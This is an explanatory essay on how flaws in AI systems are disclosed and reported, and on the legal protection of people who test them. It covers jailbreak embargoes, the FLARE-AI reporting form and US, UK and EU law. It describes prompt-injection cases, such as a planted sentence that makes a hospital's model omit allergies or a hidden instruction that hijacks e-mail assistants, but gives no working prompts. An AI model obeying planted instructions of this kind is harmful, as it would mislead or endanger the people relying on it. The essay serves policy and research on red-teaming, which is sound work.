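Whether AI researchers should copy security's openness was already controversial in 2019. That February, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the staged release that followed "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from security. Critics also drew on security practice. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two master's students at Brown University who replicated the model and published their version, objected that security researchers often wait only about a month, while OpenAI had waited several.

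In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that both sides relied too heavily on the comparison. They ask how much a publication would add to what attackers and defenders could do anyway. Attackers gain little if they would have found the information themselves, or if they lack the skill to use it. Those who gain most can use the information but could not have discovered it, a group Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone". Defenders gain if the information is new to them, an effective defence exists, and they can put it in place cheaply.

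By these tests, publishing a software vulnerability often helps defenders more than attackers. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the vulnerability completely, and customers' computers can install it automatically. Attackers may well find the vulnerability on their own, so secrecy offers little lasting protection.

Misuse of AI is often harder to defend against because it exploits people's habits. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice, and nobody can patch that habit. Software might detect artificial voices, but a company would have to monitor its calls, pay for the computing and put up with false alarms.

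Attackers can also use a detector to improve their attacks. The team that built Grover, a fake news generator, used a detector to filter out the articles it recognised. The remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the team first trained the detector on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would worsen security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

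They considered research that helps people misuse AI deliberately, and left out other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and holding laboratories to account. Their conclusion therefore has little bearing on the hiring tool, where there are no attackers to help. They suggest in an appendix that the same framework could cover accidental harm, but point out an important difference: when the technology itself is defective, its developers can repair it without anyone having to change how society works.

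The argument fits a universal jailbreak much better. A skilled attacker may be able to build one from public techniques, but someone who couldn't do that and could follow the chatbot's instructions would gain a great deal from a prompt to copy. This is a good reason to leave out the exact wording, but not to hide that the jailbreak exists, since knowing that would help such a person very little and the developer's customers need to know it.

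Rowan Zellers, one of Grover's creators, defended openness at the time, arguing that malicious people could easily build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study the attack. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, made a similar case for letting researchers use these tools. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that a government propaganda agency might manage without the publication, but many less capable people couldn't. They add that the defenders are sometimes companies like Facebook, whose own researchers would be among the first to make the same discovery. This second point seems weaker for today's AI products, because many small companies build on somebody else's model and may not hear of an attack until someone publishes it.

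Researchers sometimes defend publication by saying that a rival will publish soon anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because everyone could use it, and say researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a sensible way for a conference or professional body to choose a rule. It is less convincing as advice to one researcher in a field without one, because her silence protects nobody once the rival has published.

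Secrecy also slows defenders down. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), a review of research on attacks against language systems, found that 36% of the peer-reviewed papers in its sample were effectively closed-source. A company that wants to test its product against one of those attacks has to write the code itself, and attackers may benefit from the delay. But attackers without the code have to write it too, and the 36% figure doesn't show which side loses more time.

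### When the developer can't recall the model

In 2003 a security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. By his own account, there was no simple or completely effective remedy short of replacing the master-key system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe use the case to show how much the decision to disclose depends on how hard it is to distribute a fix, since this one would have required someone to visit every affected building in the world and change the locks.

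Developers of open-weight models have a similar problem because they can't change or recall the copies of the weights that people download and run themselves. They can release a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it. A 90-day embargo may therefore give a developer time to prepare that version without protecting anyone who keeps the old one.

The embargo can still be useful to companies that host the model for others, since they can add a filter or withdraw the model if someone tells them about the flaw. But nobody has a complete list of who has copies, and at some point so many people need to be told that telling them all amounts to publishing the flaw.

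Who should be told about a flaw in an open-weight model depends partly on who controls the affected copy. A hospital might use such a model to summarise patients' records, and a researcher might find that a sentence planted in a referral letter makes the model leave out allergies. The hospital should be told even if the developer never fixes the flaw, because it controls its copy and could have a nurse check the allergies in every summary. When an attacker uses a jailbreak to get dangerous instructions, he controls the copy. He can already remove any filter around the model and retrain it to stop refusing, so a new jailbreak adds less to what he can do. But nobody can block the jailbreak on his computer, so publishing the exact prompt does little for the public.

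Transluce says it may withhold details that would mainly help malicious actors, especially when the weakness is in an open-weight model that nobody can feasibly patch. Unlike its rule on security vulnerabilities, this exception has no time limit. That is reasonable for instructions on making a weapon, which would still be dangerous after 60 days, but it would be a poor reason to withhold how often the hospital's model leaves out an allergy.

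### How 23 suppliers responded to two related warnings

The argument for a deadline also depends on the researcher knowing which vendor to tell. Many attacks on AI work against several companies' models, and companies can respond very differently to related reports, as a well-documented case from 2021 shows.

*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) described how to mislead language systems with unusual text characters that people don't notice. For example, a letter from another alphabet can look identical to an English one, but a computer treats it as a different character. *Trojan Source*, by Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson, then showed that similar tricks worked on source code. A programmer reviewing the code would see something different from what the compiler, the software that turns source code into a working program, would read. An attacker could use this to hide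 malicious code in software that many companies rely on.

The Trojan Source researchers warned 19 suppliers of software development tools and four suppliers of large language systems before publishing. The Trojan Source embargo lasted 99 days, according to Schneier on Security's *Hiding Vulnerabilities in Source Code* (2021). iTnews' *Most programming languages vulnerable to Trojan Source attack* quotes the researchers as saying that about half the compiler maintainers they contacted during that time were working on patches or had promised them.

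Most of the affected software teams eventually acted, some after prodding. The language suppliers did much less. The following year, the researchers reported on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper that only Google had acted by the time they gave a talk on the subject, although they had since heard that Microsoft was working on a fix. They suggested several possible reasons: data scientists may have a different culture from programmers, large models take longer and cost more to rebuild and test, and the press showed less interest in attacks on machine learning.

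Four suppliers are too few to show how AI companies behave in general, and the two groups were dealing with different problems. The events also happened before ChatGPT, when fewer people used language models and most AI companies had less experience with security reports. The cost of rebuilding a model probably doesn't explain everything, because a supplier could presumably remove many of the suspicious characters before the text reached the model.

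In *Talking Trojan* (2022), Boucher and Anderson analysed the disclosure itself, comparing companies with non-profits, and companies that handled the report in-house with those that outsourced it. One vendor wanted them to use its web form, another used a bounty platform, and others preferred e-mail. Many open-source projects had no way to handle a report in secret. A summary of the paper on Light Blue Touchpaper, also titled *Talking Trojan* (2022), warns that commercial bug bounties and platforms for coordinating several vendors create conflicting incentives that could be dangerous.

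A company pays a bounty for a report about its own product, often on condition that the hunter keeps it confidential. If competitors' products have the same flaw, a hunter might lose the reward by warning those companies, but keeping quiet would leave their users exposed.

Publishing Trojan Source was useful even where a compiler's maintainers had ignored the warning. The paper proposed a definitive defence for compilers and described checks that people could add to code editors and repositories in the meantime. When a jailbreak works on several models, there is usually no comparable fix that their developers can share.

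Telling more companies also makes a leak more likely. Suppose each company has a 2% chance of leaking the jailbreak before the agreed date, independently of the others. The chance of a leak is then 2% if the researcher tells one company and about 22% if she tells twelve. But if the jailbreak works on all twelve companies' models and she tells only one, the other eleven may remain exposed until someone else reports it. She can reduce the risk by testing which models are affected and sending the full prompt only to their developers, with one publication date for all of them.

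Transluce's policy allows it to warn other developers when it reasonably believes a security vulnerability could affect their systems too. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass standard reports to everyone affected. Such a centre could also negotiate the publication date, as CERT/CC already does for ordinary software. An individual researcher may not have the time or contacts to do this.

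### How FLARE-AI would send one report to many recipients

Longpre and colleagues had the same problem in mind when they compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports, nine had some route to public disclosure, and eight had a process for sharing reports or coordinating with other organisations. The table shows a selection of eight systems from the 12.

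| Reporting system | Fields in the form | Anonymous reports | Route to public disclosure | Sharing or coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, harmful content | 12–15 | No | No | No |
| Google, AI products | 10–12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, security | 9–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 19 | Yes | Yes | No |
| CERT/CC | 23–29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
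| CISA | 28–45 | No | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | 53 | No | No | Yes |

A "yes" in the last column means a process exists, not that the organisation uses it for every report. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Recipients said that to decide what to handle first, they needed to know whether the reporter had published the flaw or planned to, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms covered this.

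The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including 14 academics and nine people from AI developers. People who report flaws wanted short forms, while those who receive the reports wanted more detail. Many AI researchers had never heard of the reporting channels at OpenAI or Anthropic, and even more did not know about coordinators such as CERT/CC. Most of the experts came from North America and Europe, so the consultation may have missed problems that reporters face elsewhere.

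FLARE-AI, the form that came out of this work, is meant to replace a dozen separate submissions with one. Suppose a researcher finds that the same hidden instruction hijacks e-mail assistants from two companies:

1. She first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. She answers no, yes and no, so the software treats her report as a vulnerability and shows her the relevant questions.
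2. She names the two assistants, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. She can also add whether she plans to publish, and when.
3. The software suggests recipients based on her answers. These would include both companies, and CERT/CC because an attacker is involved. If somebody had already lost private messages, it would also suggest an incident database.
4. She chooses who should receive the report, or downloads it and sends it herself. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy by default, which makes it a less attractive target for anyone hoping to steal unpatched vulnerabilities.

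Other organisations' software can read the finished report, so they don't have to copy it into their own systems by hand. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating disclosure. CERT/CC staff review the report, arrange disclosure with the affected companies if warranted, and can issue CVE identifiers. This process would suit the hijacked assistants but would do less for the biased hiring tool, since a CVE identifier requires an effect on security.

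The question about child sexual abuse material is there because possessing or sending the evidence can be a crime, even for someone who only wants to report that a model produces it. FLARE-AI doesn't accept such reports and directs people to the appropriate authorities. Of the 12 systems surveyed, only the AI Incident Database provided guidance on this in its reporting process.

People can already use FLARE-AI, but only as a demonstration. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced its release on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, and said that it was delivering reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the others, it gives the reporter a file and a list of suggested recipients, whom the reporter must then contact. That could still save some work, since Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in forms to report a flaw to a dozen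 organisations may take a day or more.

An easier form could also create more work for recipients. If a researcher can send one report to ten organisations with a few clicks, somebody with a finding invented by a chatbot can do the same, and ten teams will each have to check it. False reports were already a problem for curl's maintainers, even though each one went to only one team. El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* mentions experts who expect FLARE-AI to have difficulty filtering out irrelevant reports and think it will need support from organisations with enough authority to confirm the real ones.

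### Non-disclosure agreements, public databases and Article 73

In a private bounty with a non-disclosure agreement, like OpenAI's for biology, the company alone decides who else hears about a finding, which is the opposite of how FLARE-AI works. The company has good reason to keep a working prompt for weapon instructions secret. Preventing a participant from ever saying that she found one is harder to justify, particularly if the company hasn't fixed the flaw.

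These agreements can also override an evaluator's own disclosure rules. Transluce warns that it may accept confidentiality terms in return for privileged access to a system, and that those terms could prevent it from following its disclosure policy, although it would try to keep to the policy's spirit. Evaluators with privileged access may therefore be less free than others to warn people about a flaw. A company could limit this problem by adding an end date to the agreement, after which participants could describe a finding in general terms without publishing the prompt.

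Public incident databases serve people outside the company. An employer choosing a hiring tool could search the AI Incident Database for complaints about the product. But an incident gets into a database only after the system has done harm and somebody has noticed. A woman the tool rejects may never suspect discrimination, and a bounty hunter who finds a dangerous jailbreak before anybody uses it has no incident to report.

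Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to a national authority, generally within 15 days of learning about them. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify. Article 73 doesn't require anybody to publish the report, and it doesn't cover a flaw that hasn't yet caused such an incident.

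The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. The maker of a biased hiring tool is therefore unlikely to have to file an Article 73 report before December 2027. A general-purpose chatbot isn't automatically a high-risk system, so the false advice about medicines might not fall under Article 73 even then.

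FLARE-AI doesn't prepare reports in the form that regulators require, so a company couldn't comply with Article 73 by using FLARE-AI alone. El Destape reports that a proposed US law would have NIST write standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database of them. Unlike Article 73, such standards could cover flaws found before anyone gets hurt.

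## Are people who test AI protected as security researchers are?

Looking for flaws in an AI system can break the company's terms of service, which may forbid false names, automated questions or attempts to get past a safeguard. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, leading AI companies' terms prohibit independent safety research, which in effect threatens researchers with bans or even lawsuits.

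Security researchers have long faced similar threats. In the United States, companies' promises, a Justice Department policy and an exemption to copyright law now give them some protection. These protections were written with security holes in mind, so someone who tests a chatbot for bias can't assume they apply.

### What protects a security researcher in the United States

The researcher who found the hole in the invoicing program would worry mostly about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. The Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access one has, and it lets some victims sue. If the firm's disclosure policy includes a safe harbour, the firm has authorised her test in advance, as long as she follows the policy. But the firm can only give permission for its own systems, so if her test reaches another company's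 server, that company can still sue her.

A company could easily write a safe harbour that covers research into bias or false answers, but a policy that only authorises research into "vulnerabilities" may not cover it. Someone who asks a benefits chatbot 2,000 questions to see whether it misleads immigrants isn't looking for a vulnerability in the usual sense, so the company could say that the safe harbour never applied to her.

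In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability, in a way designed to avoid harm. A test for false answers doesn't fit that definition. However, under the same policy, breaking a website's terms isn't enough for federal charges, for example by creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites. A bias tester may therefore get more help from the policy's position on terms of service than from its position on research.

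*Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the disclosure project disclose.io, reported in May that the policy was still in effect and that no reform of the CFAA itself had progressed. The policy doesn't bind courts, state prosecutors or companies that want to sue, and the department could withdraw it.

The third protection is an exemption from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that forbids people to get around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. One covers good-faith security research, defined much as the Justice Department defines it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) includes this exemption, and the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption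 except one on repairing medical devices. Renewal would extend the security exemption to October 2030.

Even a security researcher may find this exemption hard to use when testing AI. She must work on a device she has lawfully acquired, or have permission from the owner of the computer that runs the program. The researcher testing invoicing software can install it on her own server, but someone testing a commercial chatbot usually can't, because the model runs on the developer's computers.

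### Fake job applicants and *Sandvig v. Barr*

The court decision most helpful to bias testers is *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020). Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, computer scientists at Northeastern University, planned to test whether the algorithms on job sites ranked candidates differently by race or gender, by creating fake job seekers and vacancies and comparing the rankings. The sites' terms forbade false information, so the researchers feared prosecution under the CFAA. They asked a federal court in Washington, D.C., to rule that the First Amendment protected their work.

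Judge John Bates concluded that breaking a public website's terms doesn't by itself violate the CFAA's ban on unauthorised access. Otherwise, he reasoned, private companies would in effect be writing criminal law whenever they changed their terms. Since the researchers' plan wasn't a crime under that ban, there was nothing left to rule on, and he never decided the free speech question.

This reasoning would help someone who invents applicants to test an AI hiring tool that anyone can sign up to use. It comes from a trial court, though, so other judges don't have to follow it. The Supreme Court also read the CFAA narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police officer had looked up a licence plate for money. The court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. It left open whether a contract alone can set the limits of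 access.

Under either decision, an ordinary jailbreak would be hard to treat as hacking when the tester has her own account and receives only the chatbot's answers to her own questions. A prompt injection that opens another customer's files is much closer to what the CFAA forbids. Bates also made clear that people who break a website's terms may still face civil claims, and neither decision stops a company from closing an account.

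### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption for AI research

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss asked the Copyright Office for a section 1201 exemption for research into bias in generative AI. The exemption would also have let researchers share their findings and techniques, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023). Its supporters included a group of academics and the Hacking Policy Council (2024), which campaigns for legal protection for security research and has advisers from companies such as HackerOne and Microsoft. These supporters wanted the exemption to cover what they called trustworthiness research, which went beyond security and safety.

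Parts of the government agreed with them. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA (2024), discussed the proposal in a letter to the Copyright Office, and Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the agency would have supported an exemption similar to the one for security research. HackerOne (2025) says the Justice Department also backed protection for people who test generative AI for bias. Senator Mark Warner called research into bias and other harmful outputs "essential to ensuring public safety and equity" in a letter quoted in Cohen's *HackerOne Applauds Senator Warner's Support for Legal Protection of AI Red Teaming*.

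The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024, on the recommendation of Shira Perlmutter, then the Register of Copyrights. In its final rule, the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) explains that the Register will recommend an exemption only if most of the evidence shows that section 1201 itself is interfering with lawful uses of copyrighted works. Perlmutter thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms. Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* quotes the rule's statement that an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns".

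If the exemption had been granted, a company couldn't have sued a researcher under section 1201 for using a jailbreak to test its chatbot for racist answers, but it could still have closed her account for breaking its terms. Perlmutter suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to deal with that problem. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office told IPWatchdog that the decision wasn't a judgement on the research itself (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

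Researchers still gained something from the refusal. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that the Office said common techniques such as jailbreak prompts, prompt injection and opening a new account after a ban don't by themselves violate section 1201. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* gives much the same interpretation. Both organisations had a reason to present a defeat as a partial victory, but their interpretation fits the Office's explanation that section 1201 wasn't the obstacle.

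A court could still disagree with the Office. The Office's view also doesn't help someone who breaks a technical lock, for example by decrypting a model's files to examine the weights.

The next round of exemptions is under way. In its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office set deadlines of 24 August 2026 for petitions and 7 December for the first comments. It has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. In May, *Policy Pulse* reported that the security community was actively seeking protection for AI trustworthiness research in this round. The Hacking Policy Council's *What We Do* lists no section 1201 filing among its work for 2026, although somebody else could have petitioned. Anyone who asks again will need a better answer to Perlmutter's objection, ideally an example of useful research that section 1201 prevents.

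### Account suspensions and the safe harbour proposal

Companies can suspend an account much more easily than they can sue, because a suspension doesn't require a lawyer or a judge and software can do it automatically. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who expose flaws.

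In January 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen reported that Midjourney had apparently banned Southen twice. They had been testing whether the company's image generator would reproduce scenes from copyrighted films. The first ban came after Southen reported his early results, and the second after he opened a new account and reported more.

A suspension can also spoil a measurement. If a tester needs 1,000 answers from each of two groups and loses her account after 600, she may have to start again on a newer version of the model. Testers who look for the worst behaviour are probably the most likely to lose their accounts, because their prompts resemble those of people who want to misuse the system.

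Southen, Longpre and other researchers proposed a remedy in March 2024, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They asked AI companies for two promises:

- **A legal safe harbour:** the company wouldn't sue over good-faith research that follows accepted disclosure practices, even if the research breaks its terms of service.
- **A technical safe harbour:** the company wouldn't suspend researchers' accounts for the same kind of work.

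The second promise is harder to keep, because a company has to distinguish a researcher from a customer with bad intentions. Under the proposal, an independent body, such as a university, could decide who qualifies. For example, a university could confirm that the tester of the benefits chatbot has a genuine research plan, and the company would then exempt her account from automatic suspension. Another option is a transparent appeals process for researchers whose accounts the company has suspended.

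Many people signed an open letter in support. The Hacking Policy Council told the Copyright Office that the number of signatures showed legal uncertainty was very likely discouraging research. The signatures show that many researchers were worried, but not how many tests people abandoned.

### What companies have promised since

In July 2023, many leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. More than a year later, according to Stanford HAI, some of these companies rewarded people for finding security flaws, but few strongly encouraged safety research or gave researchers concrete protection.

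Piao and colleagues surveyed AI vendors in 2025 and found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others. Vendors that mention AI may simply write more detailed policies. 88% of their policies listed what was in scope, compared with 49% of the rest. The safe-harbour percentages also leave out vendors without a policy. By a rough calculation, about 54 of the 264 vendors, or one in five, had a safe-harbour clause. Such a clause may not cover bias testing or prevent suspensions.

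Some of the largest developers have made a more specific commitment by signing the safety chapter of the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. They agree to give some independent evaluators access to their models and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing and publishing. The evaluators must meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing private data. This commitment is close to the 2024 proposal. But the chapter concerns severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, so it may not protect someone who tests a chatbot for wrong answers about housing support.

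HackerOne has written a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which companies can use to authorise AI testing and set out legal protections for testers. HackerOne (2026) recommended it as a model to the British government in February. Its submission lists Amazon and Anthropic as customers but doesn't name any company that has adopted the safe harbour. If companies adopted this standard text, researchers wouldn't have to interpret each company's own wording.

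### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 bans unauthorised access to computers and has no statutory defence for good-faith research. The CyberUp Campaign, which wants to change this, published a briefing in spring 2026 on how Britain was falling behind. *Policy Pulse* reports that the briefing listed eight places where researchers already had legal protection, including Australia, the United States and five EU countries. Including the United States is generous, because the Justice Department's policy is only an instruction to prosecutors.

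The EU leaves most of the criminal law on hacking to its members. Its 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, encourages them to adopt guidelines on not prosecuting security researchers but doesn't give researchers immunity. Belgium changed its law in 2023 to protect people who report vulnerabilities promptly and do no more than necessary to find them. These measures concern security, so someone who tests AI for bias in Europe faces much the same uncertainty as in the United States. A tester who only types questions into her own account may have less need of a defence against hacking charges, but she can still lose the account.

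### Would immunity protect people who misuse AI?

Someone who wants to make a nerve agent can call himself a researcher, and critics worry that broad immunity would protect him. This objection is stronger against protecting researchers' accounts from suspension than against limiting lawsuits. A company's promise not to sue would do little to protect him, because the police could still arrest him. But companies rely on suspensions to interrupt misuse, and they couldn't do that if they spared everyone who claimed to be testing.

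Supporters of safe harbours reply that protection should depend on what people do, whatever they call themselves. A company could require testers to stop once they have shown that a safeguard fails, keep dangerous output private and report it promptly. Anyone who sold the jailbreak or posted the output would lose protection. These rules don't stop someone who quietly collects the output for his own use, because he may not visibly break any of them.

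Vetting people beforehand deals with him better, but it also keeps out some good testers. Farley, who won a bounty at DEF CON in 2024, had to ask what a model card was, and the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer. Either might have failed a check of academic credentials. A company that does its own vetting could also turn away its critics. An independent body would have less reason to exclude them, and could hear appeals from people whose accounts the company had suspended.

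Companies don't have to vet every tester. A test for false answers about housing support produces nothing that would help a criminal, so a company could protect anyone who runs one and follows published rules. It could vet only the people whose tests might produce weapon instructions, much as OpenAI already restricts its biology bounties to people it has approved.

CyberUp's proposed defence for security researchers would help to judge disputed cases. As *Policy Pulse* describes it, the defence would depend on the balance of harm and benefit, and on whether the person acted proportionately, had good intentions and was competent. A tester who got one dangerous step out of a chatbot and reported it would have a much better defence than one who collected the full instructions.

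### When the evidence is itself illegal

A tester who checks whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children can commit a crime if the safeguard fails, because she then has an illegal image on her computer. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly produce or possess such images, including computer-generated ones indistinguishable from photographs of a real child. The law has no general exception for safety testing, and a good motive is no defence.

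The law includes a narrow defence for someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. This might help a person who comes across one by accident, but it wouldn't cover a systematic test, which needs many outputs. A company's safe harbour can't help either, because a company can't authorise a crime, even by its own staff.

Reporting is dangerous too, because bounty programs normally require a proof of concept. Child-safety experts warned Longpre and colleagues that people could accidentally distribute illegal images when filing a report.

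Developers can test parts of the system without producing an image. They can compare training data with digital fingerprints of known illegal images, or switch off image generation and check whether a filter blocks written requests. The second test shows how often the filter misses a request, but not what the model would have generated.

In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would create a legal route for the full test. Ministers could authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to check whether models can produce these images, extreme pornography, or intimate images made without the subject's consent. The government said experts would help design safeguards against leaks and support for testers.

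Authorised testing of this kind is closer to a conventional red team than to a bounty, because the testers need permission before they start and the public can't take part. It lacks the variety of testers that makes bounties useful, but an open contest would invite thousands of people to create illegal images. A member of the public who comes across such an image should report it to the police or a hotline without copying it.
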